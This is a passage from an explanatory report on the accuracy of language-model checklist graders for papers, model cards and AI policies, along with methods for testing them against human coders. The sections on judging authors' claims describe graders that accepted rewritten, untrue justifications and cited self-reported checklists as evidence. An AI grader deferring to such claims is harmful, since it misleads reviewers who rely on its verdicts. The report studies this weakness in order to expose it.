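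GPT-4 agreed with the labels 86.6% of the time. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, calls this comparable to human performance. The only human figure in Liu and Shah's study is for the papers' authors, whose answers also agreed with the labels 86.6% of the time. But Liu and Shah had selected only cases where the authors answered yes, so a program that always answered yes would have done equally well.

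GPT-4 was better than such a program, as one can work out from the other counts that Liu and Shah report:

| | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no or NA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers yes | 94 | 4 |
| GPT-4 gives another answer | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 103 | 16 |

Its true positive rate was 91% and its true negative rate 75%, if "no" and "NA" both count as a no. Three of the 12 answers counted as true negatives were still wrong, for example because GPT-4 confused "no" with "NA". With only 16 unmet items, the real true negative rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. Eight of the nine missed yes answers concerned evidence that was not in the text, such as information in a figure.

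### What the 2024 assistant received and returned

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the assistant, which sent GPT-4 a separate request for each of the 15 checklist questions. Each request contained the question and its guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the paper with its appendices. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and then gave a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 0 for critical issues. Authors saw a green mark for a 1 and an orange one, "needs improvement", for the other two scores. Reviewers did not see the results.

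A green mark does not mean that the paper meets the item. The assistant judged whether the author's answer was right and well justified, and an honest "no" can be both. For the question about error bars, the correct results would be:

| Paper reports error bars | Author's answer | Assistant's mark | Checklist grader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, with the section | Green | Yes |
| No | Yes | Orange | No |
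| No | No, with a good reason | Green | No |
| Yes | No | Orange | Yes |

Many green marks went to authors who had answered "NA" to questions about theory or human participants, so adding up the green marks would not give a score for the paper.

### Satisfied volunteers

The organisers received 539 responses to a survey before use and 234 submissions to the assistant, which covered 184 different papers. Afterwards, 63 people submitted 78 survey responses. Over 70% of the authors found the assistant useful. Counting only one response per person, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share with a positive view of the assistant's usefulness fell by 20 percentage points after people tried it.

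These figures do not measure accuracy. An author can welcome a suggestion to add detail even if the original text already satisfied the checklist item. Authors also have reason to complain about an unjustified orange mark but not about an unjustified green one, so their complaints reveal few false yes answers.

The survey asked authors whether they agreed that the feedback was accurate. This was the only one of its four statements for which Goldberg and colleagues do not report a statistically significant majority in agreement. The responses are opinions about a whole page of feedback, and nobody independently answered the 15 questions for these papers, so the false yes and false no rates are unknown.

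Volunteers may also view the assistant more favourably than other authors would, and the follow-up survey received no response for two thirds of the submissions. Goldberg and colleagues found that respondents had begun with much the same expectations as non-respondents. This is some reassurance, but the two groups could still have had different experiences with the assistant.

Of the 78 responses, 52 included comments on problems. Twenty of the 52 reported inaccuracy, and 14 reported excessive strictness. GPT-4's feedback treated a thought experiment in one author's paper as a real experiment that needed more detail. Another author had discussed "interpretability", and the feedback treated the research as involving human participants. Authors more often complained that the feedback called for things already in the paper. Each report of inaccuracy might have been about one answer or ten, so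 the share of wrong answers can't be inferred from the 38% of comments that reported inaccuracy.

### Why every paper needed improvement

The complaints about strictness are understandable. Every submission received between 8 and 13 orange marks out of 15, and more than half received at least 12. Some of these marks were surely deserved, but authors learn little about which items to fix first from a grader that flags most of them for every paper.

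Much of this probably comes from the prompt, which asked for feedback "aiming to improve the paper quality" before the score. Almost any paper can be improved, and GPT-4 typically made four to six points per question. After listing shortcomings, it was unlikely to conclude that there were no issues. It also strayed from the questions, for instance by raising reproducibility in answer to the code of ethics question. When the researchers had GPT-4 sort the feedback on error bars into categories, one broad category of statistical advice covered 228 of the 234 submissions.

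Goldberg and colleagues write that they told GPT-4 to use the score 0 sparingly and merged the two lower scores because its evaluations might be too harsh. Merging the scores made the instruction largely pointless, since an answer scored 0.5 instead of 0 was still shown in orange. It also hid the difference between a minor fault and a critical one.

The prompt printed in the paper's appendix does not match this description. In the appendix, "sparingly" applies to the 0.5 score, and answers with "mild issues" still get a 1. If this was the prompt used, it discouraged the middle score and could have pushed borderline answers up or down. The tests of question wording showed that small differences like this can change a grader's answers, so anyone who publishes results should include the exact prompt.

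The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of a paper, and warned the author if the paper was longer. Appendices come at the end, and the NeurIPS guidelines allow authors to put proofs and full experimental details there. The cut could therefore remove the passage that an author's justification cited, making a correct "yes" look unsupported.

The text extraction software also had trouble at first with section titles, irregular spacing in the checklists and joined letters such as "fi", which can prevent quotations from matching. The team fixed these faults as it found them, but the assistant never received figures, tables or linked files, so a paper that showed its error bars only in a graph would have seemed to have none.

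Models that accept a PDF directly avoid some of these problems. Predoi (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, gave Gemini 3 Flash (2025) the original files because plain text can lose the boundary between a limitations section and its neighbours. The model correctly identified all 48 papers that had a limitations section and all 30 that did not. However, finding a heading is easy, and changing the format does not help when the evidence is in a separate file. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026) reports that the same model sometimes wrongly answered "no" because details of the statistics or computing resources were in supplementary material it had not received.

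### Judging the author's claims instead of the paper

Showing the author's answer to the grader carries a more serious risk. To test what would happen if a conference used the assistant to screen papers, Goldberg and colleagues had another model rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers. The assistant became more lenient on 14 of the 15 questions and accepted some untrue justifications, which a grader that compared each claim with the paper should have rejected. NeurIPS (2024) concluded in its own summary of the experiment that the assistant could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

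Honest authors also worked on their justifications more than on their papers. In the survey, 35 responses described planned changes. Fourteen mentioned better justifications, six more detail about experiments, data or computing resources, and two correcting a wrong answer on the checklist. Authors changed at least one justification for 39 of the 40 papers they submitted a second time. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length.

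Changing a justification did not help authors much. The assistant's verdict improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the verdict still changed 19% of the time, improving in 7% of cases and getting worse in 12%. Some of these papers may have changed between the two submissions, but random variation in GPT-4's answers probably accounts for part of the 19%. Three authors complained that they had received different feedback on identical files.

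Opritoiu (2026), in *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, another bachelor's thesis, shows the same weakness in a newer model. Opritoiu gave Gemini 3 Flash 30 cases in which the author's checklist was attached to the paper, and asked for a verdict with a verbatim quotation:

| What the checklist claimed | True of the paper? | Evidence taken from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the code | No | 8 of 10 |
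| Details of the computing resources | No | 5 of 10 |
| Details of the experimental settings | Yes | 0 of 10 |

The model quoted the checklist as evidence only when the paper contained none. A simple text search would not catch this, because the quoted words do occur in the file. A warning in capital letters not to rely on the authors' answers did not stop the model from doing this, although its final verdict was right in 24 of the 30 cases. With six errors in total, it caught at least 14 of the 20 false claims. Only removing the checklist from the file made the model rely entirely on the paper.

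The sample is small, but the problem could arise with any document that describes its own compliance. The finding also lends some support to the suspicion that chatbots overrate systematic reviews partly because the reviews say they followed PRISMA. It is safer to have the grader answer from the paper without seeing the author's claims, then compare its answers with the author's.

### Grading without the author's answers

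Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, followed the first half of this procedure. Gemini 3 Flash filled in a 16-item version of the checklist for 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024, after software had removed the authors' answers. Five people had annotated the papers, mostly one person per paper. The model agreed with them on 85% of the answers on average, but the items differed greatly:

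| Item | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental settings | 99% | 0.93 |
| Claims match the paper's contributions | 99% | 0.00 |
| Assumptions and proofs | 95% | 0.90 |
| Computing resources | 85% | 0.60 |
| Error bars and statistical significance | 79% | 0.64 |
| Documentation of new data or code | 68% | 0.42 |
| Effects on society | 60% | 0.35 |
| Licences for existing data and code | 40% | 0.12 |

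The kappa for the item on claims is zero because the sample contained only accepted papers, nearly all of which met the item. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model would detect a paper that did not meet it.

On licences, the model usually answered no unless the paper named the licence, while the annotators accepted a citation to the source. Simeonova treats the annotators' answers as correct, but the checklist question is whether the licence and terms of use are "explicitly mentioned", and under its guidelines authors should name the licence. By that rule, many of the no answers that seemed wrong were probably right. On new data and code, the model was too lenient and accepted any link to a repository, although it could not see what was in it.

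The low agreement on effects on society is harder to interpret. Wielinga, who used the same model and collection of papers, found that the model often answered "no" because a paper had no section with that heading, even when the authors discussed the subject elsewhere. Simeonova found that the model accepted quite brief discussions, while the annotators expected both positive and negative effects but thought fewer papers needed to discuss them. Differences between the two prompts may explain part of the contrast. Simeonova's prompt also allowed "NA" to mean either that a question did not apply or that the information was unavailable, so a paper that omitted something could reasonably receive either "no" or "NA".

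Opritoiu suspects that asking several questions at once makes the model miss details. With three questions in one prompt, it answered the computing resources question correctly for 80% of 76 papers, and it often answered no by mistake. But Simeonova put all 16 questions into one prompt and got 85% on the same question, so the number of questions probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Conferences and checklists after 2024

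No later conference seems to have published results from a checklist grader used on its submissions. Conferences have instead experimented with complete reviews by language models. AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, piloted these reviews for its 2026 edition and labelled them as written by a model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked participants whether ICML should try the same. Such reviews have no fixed list of items, so false yes and false no answers are much harder to count.

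Research on checklists has continued outside live submission systems with *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which derives the questions from past reviews. Language models group similar points from those reviews and turn each group into a question to ask about a paper. One test measures how many of 32 points raised by human reviewers a model also finds with the checklist. This is a kind of true positive rate for problems and does not measure how many unfounded objections the model raises.

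*CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool that chooses the appropriate checklist for a manuscript and fills it in. Experts recorded whether each required piece of information was present and, if so, which text contained it. Their records can be used to check both the tool's answers and the passages it relies on, which was impossible with the 2024 survey responses.

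## AI companies' documents and AI policies scored by models

AI companies describe their models in documents called model cards or system cards. Some also publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they plan to use for dangerous models. Scoring these documents is like scoring medical papers, except that the information is spread over many web pages and much of the wording is vague.

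### An agent working beside human researchers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored the developers of large AI models since 2023, consists of 100 yes/no items about what a company discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own disclosures. The other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not, so the research team searched for public information about them. The team also ran an agent on the same items, using Claude 4 (2025) with the ability to search the web and read PDFs.

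For each item, the agent received the definition, the criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten searches, restricted to sources such as the company's own website and its pages on code-sharing sites. It then returned the evidence with links, a list of what was missing, a justification, a confidence figure and a score, which was to be 1 only "if ALL criteria clearly satisfied". Team members compared this evidence with their own and recorded who had found more relevant information:

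| Subject of the items | Items, all six companies | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources | 204 | 17 | 3 |
| The model and its release | 180 | 15 | 23 |
| Use after release | 216 | 16 | 52 |
| Total | 600 | 48 | 78 |

The agent missed information that the humans found on 4 to 16 items per company (8 on average) and found more than they did on 8 to 17 (13 on average). For every company except Alibaba, the items where it found more outnumbered those where it missed information. Alibaba had 16 of each. The agent and the humans found about the same information on the remaining 474 items, though many of these presumably had nothing to find. The agent ran on an Anthropic model, but its results for Anthropic (9 missed, 13 extra) were close to the average.

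These counts are not error rates, because finding more information about an item does not mean the company meets it. The human researchers mostly erred by overlooking material. The agent also overlooked material, but it returned passages that only looked relevant too, and its long answers left more room for them. Wan and colleagues do not say how many such passages there were, but they report that recognising them often took deep expertise.

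The team could calculate the agent's false yes rate from data it already has, since the agent answered yes or no on all 600 items and people scored the same items. The paper does not compare the two sets of answers.

### Information deep inside long documents

The agent did worst, relative to the humans, on the items about data, computing power and other resources. Wan and colleagues suggest that these items require a thorough reading of a few documents, whereas information about a model's use is scattered over many pages but easy to understand once found. For example, a reward programme for reporting security flaws may well have its own web page. One of the data items is about how the people who produced training data were paid, where they live and what protections they have, for each of the five largest sources of such data. The answer could be spread over a technical report's main text,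 a footnote and an appendix, and a grader would have to notice if it covered only three of the five sources.

The counts fit this explanation only partly. The agent missed information at similar rates in all three areas, on about 8% of the items on resources, 8% of those on the model and 7% of those on its use. The humans' performance varied much more. The agent found more than they did on 24% of the items on use, but on only 1.5% of those on resources.

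However, some of the companies disclose almost nothing about their resources. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 available points, and xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each, so 17 misses is a lot. Language may also have played a part, since eight of the 17 concern Alibaba and a Chinese-speaking researcher handled the documents that were not in English.

People made all the final decisions. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-item pairs, agreed on 89.4% and discussed the rest. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.75 if each member answered yes 31% of the time, roughly the average score at this stage.

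The companies then had a chance to object or disclose more, and the average score rose by 9.7 points to 40.7. Since companies have no reason to challenge undeserved points, this review would probably leave most of a lenient grader's false yes answers uncorrected.

### A score of 14 and a score of about 80%

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used only language models for the scoring. For each of 50 AI models, their software searched for public documents on topics such as training data or tests for deception. Three graders labeled each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label was used. The paper does not name the graders or explain what happens when they give three different labels.

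The whole run cost less than $3, or under a tenth of a cent per label, which suggests small models reading short extracts. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings. Its description of the system as validated on several kinds of AI models refers to the variety of documents the system processed. A vote among three graders cannot replace a human reference, because models often make the same errors, as the fourteen checkers of programming feedback did.

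The Atlas gives xAI about 80%, while the Index gives it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Lenient graders are an obvious suspect, but the two projects also measured different things:

| | Index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1 in the paper's own review of documents; the models behind the 80% are not listed |
| Weight of risks, safety tests and safeguards | About 15% | 49% |
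| Weight of data, computing power and other resources | 34% | 20% |
| Answers | Yes or no, with every criterion met for a yes | Detailed, mentioned or absent |
| Sources | The company's own publications | Public documents found by a search service |
| Final decision | Two people, after discussion | Majority of three language models |

These differences could produce a very large gap in scores even if the graders made no errors. Under the Atlas's weights, a company that documented everything except its training data, hardware, software and energy use would score 80%. In the Index, it would earn few or none of the 34 points for resources.

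The Atlas also awards 3.5 points for stating the developer's name, the model's version and its release date. In the Index, a single point for basic information requires disclosing the model's size, components, architecture, and types of input and output. xAI is one of six companies that earned no points in this group of items, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

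For xAI in 2025, both the Index and Mamirov and colleagues relied on public information, so a difference in sources does not explain the gap. Mamirov and colleagues contrast their use of public documents with the Index's reliance on information from developers, but they cite the 2024 edition, for which that was true.

None of this shows that the Atlas's graders were right. They did not mark everything as present, since the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for deception tests (4 per model). But it looks odd that OpenAI is not among the companies Mamirov and colleagues name as reaching 80%, which are xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. In their own reading of five companies' documents, they found that OpenAI's had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, the category with the most weight.

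Older models with thinner documentation could have lowered OpenAI's average. The graders could also have labelled brief mentions as detailed, or filled gaps with information about a famous company from their training data. People would have to label the same documents under the Atlas's rules to determine which explanation is correct.

### Models compared with lawyers and policy researchers

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) to check a model card against several laws. It pairs each section of the card with each article of each law and scores the pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation). For comparison, three lawyers scored 324 pairs involving the EU's AI Act and a Californian privacy law, and the median of their scores served as the human reference.

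PASTA's violation scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.63. They differed from the lawyers' by 0.28 points on average, and 94% were within one point. Low scores were the most common, so a system could do well on the last two measures by always giving a low score. If 90% of the pairs deserved a 0 and the rest a 3, a system that always answered 0 would be off by 0.3 points on average and within one point 90% of the time. PASTA did better than such a system, since the correlation shows that it distinguished between pairs. The lawyers themselves agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical ratings) of 0.59.

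PASTA tended to score serious violations too low. Yang and colleagues interpret this as caution. An auditor would probably consider it risky, because understating a violation, like a false yes, makes a system look more compliant than it is.

The test may have left out more violations that PASTA missed, because the team picked the six sections of each model card to which PASTA had given the highest average violation scores. Sections in which PASTA wrongly found no violation were therefore less likely to reach the lawyers. PASTA also skips pairs that seem irrelevant, which reduced one full set from 4,907 pairs to 2,204. It cannot find violations in pairs it skips by mistake.

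Yang and colleagues observed that when they put more than 15 pairs into a single request, the answers became shorter and less accurate and often omitted important details of the law. This supports the suspicion from the medical studies that graders are less thorough when they answer many items at once.

The results were worse when the models had to judge how similar two policies were. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested five open models, mostly from 2025: Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B. The models scored the similarity of documents from 0 to 5 under 15 headings, such as data quality or information sharing. Three AI safety researchers did the same for two pairs of documents, each made up of the same research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute and a different White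 House document.

On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points. In the published human scores, the researchers differed from one another by about 0.8 points on average. At best, the models were about as close to the researchers as a fixed score of 2 under every heading, which would have been off by 1.1 points.

Missed passages are probably not the main cause, since both the models and the researchers worked from activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted. The researchers also saw summaries and comparisons written by a model. Semitsu and colleagues suspect the prompt, which described each score in only a few words and gave no examples. They do not report whether the models scored too high or too low, so it is unclear whether the models were too lenient.

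Human ratings can also be an unreliable reference. In *MetaGAI* (2026), a test of software that writes model cards and similar documents for datasets, two annotators rated the quality of 100 such documents, and their scores correlated at only 0.44. Scores from Qwen3 235B (2025) correlated at 0.70 with one annotator's and 0.37 with the other's, so a study with a single annotator could have found the model either quite good or rather poor. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides a public test set of model-written samples that legal experts have annotated for compliance with the EU's AI Act.

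### Scores for bills without a human reference

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI bills and other policies on how strongly they relate to five goals: safety, national security, competition, civil rights and industrial policy. They had six commercial models, mostly from 2025, score example policies from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with the output of their own program, not with human scores. The program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the passage is to a description of the goal.

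The scores differed enormously. Here are three sets for the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts large online platforms:

| Scored by | Competition | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| The team's program | 50.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 0 |

The commercial models' scores also differed from each other. For the AI provisions of a US defence act, DeepSeek V3.2 gave national security a score of 38.75 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 71.3.

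Carvão and colleagues conclude that the commercial models detect a policy's main subject but miss its secondary ones. They may be right, but the low scores for industrial policy could also be correct. The team's criteria for that goal include jobs, research funding, domestic manufacturing, computing capacity and energy, and a strict reader might find little about these in a law on online platforms. The program measures only whether a subject is present. The researchers acknowledge that it does not distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it or grant exemptions. A bill that exempted AI companies from competition law could therefore score well on competition.

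The team interviewed 24 experts about the goals and criteria. The goal the program scored highest matched the team's own classification for 73 of 91 policies, and the team also spot-checked the classifications against subject tags in a larger database. Neither the interviews nor these comparisons show whether a model's score of 0 or 100 is right.

### Safety frameworks coded with a model in 2026

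Models also help researchers code the commitments in safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes that AI developers made to these documents. Claude Fable 5.1 helped code 710 rows of commitments using a codebook the author had fixed in advance. It also repeated the coding three times and recoded 249 disputed rows blind. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded a sample of 50 units as a further check. The author reviewed all the output and compared every disputed row with the original texts before making the final decision.

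The procedure is careful, but its weakness is that every additional coder was a Claude model. About 35% of the rows were in dispute, which shows how hard the task is. If all the coders misread a commitment in the same way, the row might never have been disputed, and only the author's general review could have caught the mistake. There seems to be no published comparison of a model's yes/no answers about safety frameworks or system cards with answers from people who coded the same documents independently.

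### How a vague commitment becomes a yes

Suppose a checklist for safety frameworks includes the item "Does the company commit to publishing the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities?" One framework contains the sentence "We aim to share relevant findings from our evaluations where appropriate."

A grader could easily answer yes, even though "aim to", "relevant" and "where appropriate" would let the company publish nothing and still comply. The sentence is about the right subject and its wording is close to the item's, with "share" for "publish" and "findings" for "results". Checking that the quotation appears in the document would not catch the error, because it does appear there.

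Whether yes is wrong depends on the rule that comes with the item. A loose rule might be: "Answer yes if the framework says that the company publishes its test results or intends to." A strict one might be: "Answer yes only if the company would break its own framework by publishing no results." Here is how they apply to four possible sentences:

| Sentence in the framework | Loose rule | Strict rule |
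|---|---|---|
| "We will publish the results of all such tests when we release a model." | Yes | Yes |
| "We will publish our test results unless this would create a security risk." | Yes | Depends on how the rule treats exceptions |
| "We aim to share relevant findings from our evaluations where appropriate." | Yes | No |
| "Openness about testing is essential to public trust." | No | No |

Under the loose rule, "yes" is the correct answer for the third sentence. It is a false yes only if the human coders followed the strict rule. If nobody wrote a rule, the grader and the coders each have to apply their own standard, and some of the measured errors will reflect only the difference between those standards.

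The choice can also reverse a ranking. In this example, two companies' frameworks are graded on 40 items without a single mistake:

| | Firm commitments | Vague commitments | Nothing relevant | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 16 | 12 | 12 | 70% | 40% |
| Company B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 55% | 50% |

Company A leads by 15 points under the loose rule and trails by 10 under the strict one, because it has many more vague commitments.

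Wan and colleagues tightened several of the Index's rules for this reason. Earlier editions gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which rewarded descriptions as broad as "text generation". The new rule requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised in the later stages of training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but it isn't possible to say how much of the fall is due to stricter rules, because more than half of the items were new, the selection of companies had changed, and fewer companies wrote their own reports.

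Some of the Index's rules became more generous. For example, a developer that trains its model on another company's computers may not know how much energy the training used. It now earns the point if it says it doesn't know and names the company that has the figure. A grader without this rule would probably give a false no, so each item needs its own rule in addition to any general instruction to be strict.

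A list of binding words such as "will" and "must" would not be enough to identify commitments. "We will consider publishing our results" contains "will" but does not commit the company to publishing. "The company publishes all test results at release" contains neither word, and could be either a binding rule or a description of current practice. The checklist has to specify how to treat such sentences.

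One solution is to have the grader label each commitment as firm, vague or absent and quote any words that weaken it. The score can then be calculated under both rules. The Atlas uses similar labels, but its paper does not state how many points a topic labeled "mentioned" earns. Publishing the labels would show that 12 of Company A's 28 points under the loose rule came from vague commitments.

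## Testing a grader against human coders

In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with human coders on the Question Appraisal System, a checklist researchers use to find faults in draft survey questions. The checklist has 27 yes/no items, such as whether the wording is vague or the question asks two things at once. A yes means a fault, so a lenient grader says no too often on this checklist.

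Students on a master's course wrote 118 questions and graded them. An expert and GPT-4 (2023) then graded the same questions. The expert found 12.1 faults per question on average, the students 6.3 and GPT-4 3.5. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 62.9% of the answers, but someone who never reported a fault would have agreed on 55%. The published rates imply that GPT-4 found about 23% of the expert's faults and reported no fault on about 95% of the items where the expert saw none.

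Two more experts, another novice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) graded 30 of the questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates and is approximate:

| Rater | Items marked as faults | Agreement with the first expert | First expert's faults also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 66% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 66% | 37% |
| Students | 24% | 65% | 37% |
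| Another novice | 22% | 59% | 28% |
| Second expert | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Third expert | 39% | 71% | 61% |
| Someone who reports no faults | 0% | 55% | 0% |

The second expert found only half of the faults the first expert reported, so finding 37% of them is a better result than it sounds. The three experts agreed with each other on 71% to 73% of the answers, and Roberts and colleagues do not treat any expert's answers as the truth. The second expert reported so few faults that a rater who reported none would have agreed with that expert on 73% of the answers. GPT-4's agreement with the second expert was 73.3%, which is similar to the agreement between experts but barely higher than that of a rater who reported no faults.

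Both models reported fewer faults than any of the experts, so it is more certain that they under-report faults than by how much. Claude did much better than GPT-4 on faults that could bias people's answers, such as sensitive wording, where it found 62% of the faults reported by the first expert, compared with 21% for GPT-4.

### Coding the documents by hand

The survey study had one expert's answers for most of its questions. A test of a checklist grader can have a firmer reference if the team works in this order:

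1. Write the coding rules. For each item, state what earns a yes and how to treat vague wording, exceptions and events that never happened. Two people try the rules on a few documents and rewrite them where they disagree.
2. Draw documents at random from those the grader will score. If they contain few unmet items, add planted documents and report the results on those separately.
3. Have two people code every document independently, without seeing the model's answers.
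4. Settle the differences by discussion, with a third person for the hard cases. Keep the original answers, because they show how well the two people agreed.
5. Tune the prompt on one set of documents. Then fix the prompt and the model version, and run the grader on a different set.
6. Report four counts for each item: how many documents met it, how many of those the grader missed, how many did not meet it, and how many of those the grader marked yes.

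Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* how much work the first step takes. They wrote 37 questions about how research papers describe their human evaluations. In each of four rounds, two people coded five papers, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. The coders then trained for three weeks, but the contributors still agreed with the lead authors only 81% of the time on yes/no questions (kappa 0.51).

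Coders should label the documents without seeing the model's answers, which can influence their own. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's suggestions changed how people labelled subjective material. Using labels influenced in this way as the reference can make the model look more accurate than it is.

A separate test set shows whether a prompt works on documents other than those used to write it. Mei and colleagues refined their prompts for GPT-4o-mini on 26 papers and tested them on 125 others. The split has to be by document, since two items from the same policy may depend on the same paragraph. Human labels used for tuning should not be reused to correct the scores. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) assigns each human label to either tuning or correction.

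The counts for each item matter because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's answers to it are useful. Mei and colleagues kept the model's answers to any question on which it was more than 75% accurate. Only 6% of the papers they coded by hand described filtering out bad data, so a model that always answered no to that question would have been about 94% accurate.

### How many answers to code

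Unmet items usually determine the size of the sample, because they are scarcer than met ones and the true negative rate depends on them alone. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

unmet items needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

If the true negative rate is near 0.7 and the team wants to know it to within 0.1, this gives 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 81 unmet items. If 20% of the items are unmet, the team has to code about 405 answers to find that many. Halving the margin quadruples the work:

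| Margin | Unmet items | Answers to code if 20% are unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36 | 180 |
| 0.10 | 81 | 405 |
| 0.05 | 323 | 1,615 |

The same 405 answers include 324 met items, enough to measure a true positive rate of 0.95 to within about 0.02.

A margin of 0.1 is fine for deciding whether a grader is usable, but rather wide for correcting its scores. Suppose a grader with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.7 scores a large set of documents whose correct average score is 60%. The grader's average will be 69%. Correcting that average gives 53% if the true negative rate was estimated at 0.6, and 65% if it was estimated at 0.8.

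Measuring a single item this precisely would take 81 documents that fail it, or about 405 documents in all. Few teams can hand-code that many, but a much smaller sample can reveal the worst items. If ten documents fail an item and the grader marks all ten yes, its true negative rate on that item is very probably below about 30%.

### Why answers from one document are not independent

The formula that gives 405 answers assumes that errors are independent, but errors within a document often have a common cause. If the software loses a table, the grader may miss several disclosures at once. If a company writes vaguely throughout, a grader that accepts one vague sentence will probably accept the next. Eleven documents with 40 items each may therefore be too few, even though they supply 440 answers.

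The formula that turned ten correlated judges into 3.5 independent ones also applies here. A document with 40 items, 20% of them unmet, has eight unmet items. If the correlation between the grader's errors on these is 0.1, the team needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many:

| Correlation within a document | Unmet items needed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 138 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 252 | 32 |

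Coding part of the checklist in many documents is therefore better than coding all of it in a few. With a correlation of 0.1, ten randomly chosen items in each of 45 documents give the same precision as all 40 items in 18 documents. The coders give 450 answers instead of 720, but they have more documents to read.

The team will rarely know the correlation before the test. Afterwards, it can calculate a confidence interval without knowing the correlation by resampling whole documents. It draws as many documents as the test contains, allowing repeats, calculates the error rate, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of these error rates is the 95% confidence interval. With only ten or so documents, even this interval is likely to be too narrow.

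### Agreement measures when most answers are yes

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both subtract the agreement expected by chance. When 95% of the answers are yes, two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time. Agreement can exceed chance by only about 10 percentage points, so a few disagreements lower the coefficient sharply.

Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently. If the two raters' average share of yes answers is q, chance agreement is 2 × q × (1 − q). This is 50% when yes and no are equally common and falls towards zero as one answer takes over. Lopsided answers therefore don't lower AC1 in the same way, but they create another problem:

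| Grader | Items met | Accuracy | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of met and 95% of unmet items | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same grader | 95% | 95% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Always says yes | 95% | 95% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

Kappa and alpha make a good grader look mediocre in the second row. AC1 doesn't, but it scores a grader that never reads the document even higher, which is the worse fault for someone worried about false yes answers.

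Roberts and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa is unstable when few items are faults. AC1 was 0.62 between GPT-4 and the students and 0.36 between GPT-4 and the expert, and they conclude that models find faults more like novices than like experts. But kappa, calculated from the pooled rates in their paper, is higher for the expert (about 0.20) than for the students (about 0.13). GPT-4 agreed with the students on 73.5% of the answers, and a rater who reported no faults would have agreed with them on 76.3%. AC1 for the students seems to be high mainly because they and GPT-4 both reported few faults, not because they found the same ones.

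For rating scales, Gwet's AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over alpha for skewed ratings, based on a test of six older models that graded legal search results from 1 to 4. The results depend on how much credit is given for a near miss. AC2 was higher than alpha for all six models with one weighting, but lower for five of them with the other, including GPT-4o, which had an AC2 of 0.63 and an alpha of 0.70.

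A study that reports any of these coefficients should also report the two error rates and each rater's share of yes answers, so readers can see how much of the agreement comes from answering yes nearly every time.

### The alternative annotator test

Error rates do not say how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with the people it would replace. The test needs at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 coded items:

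1. Set one coder aside.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining coders agree with the model, and how many agree with the coder set aside.
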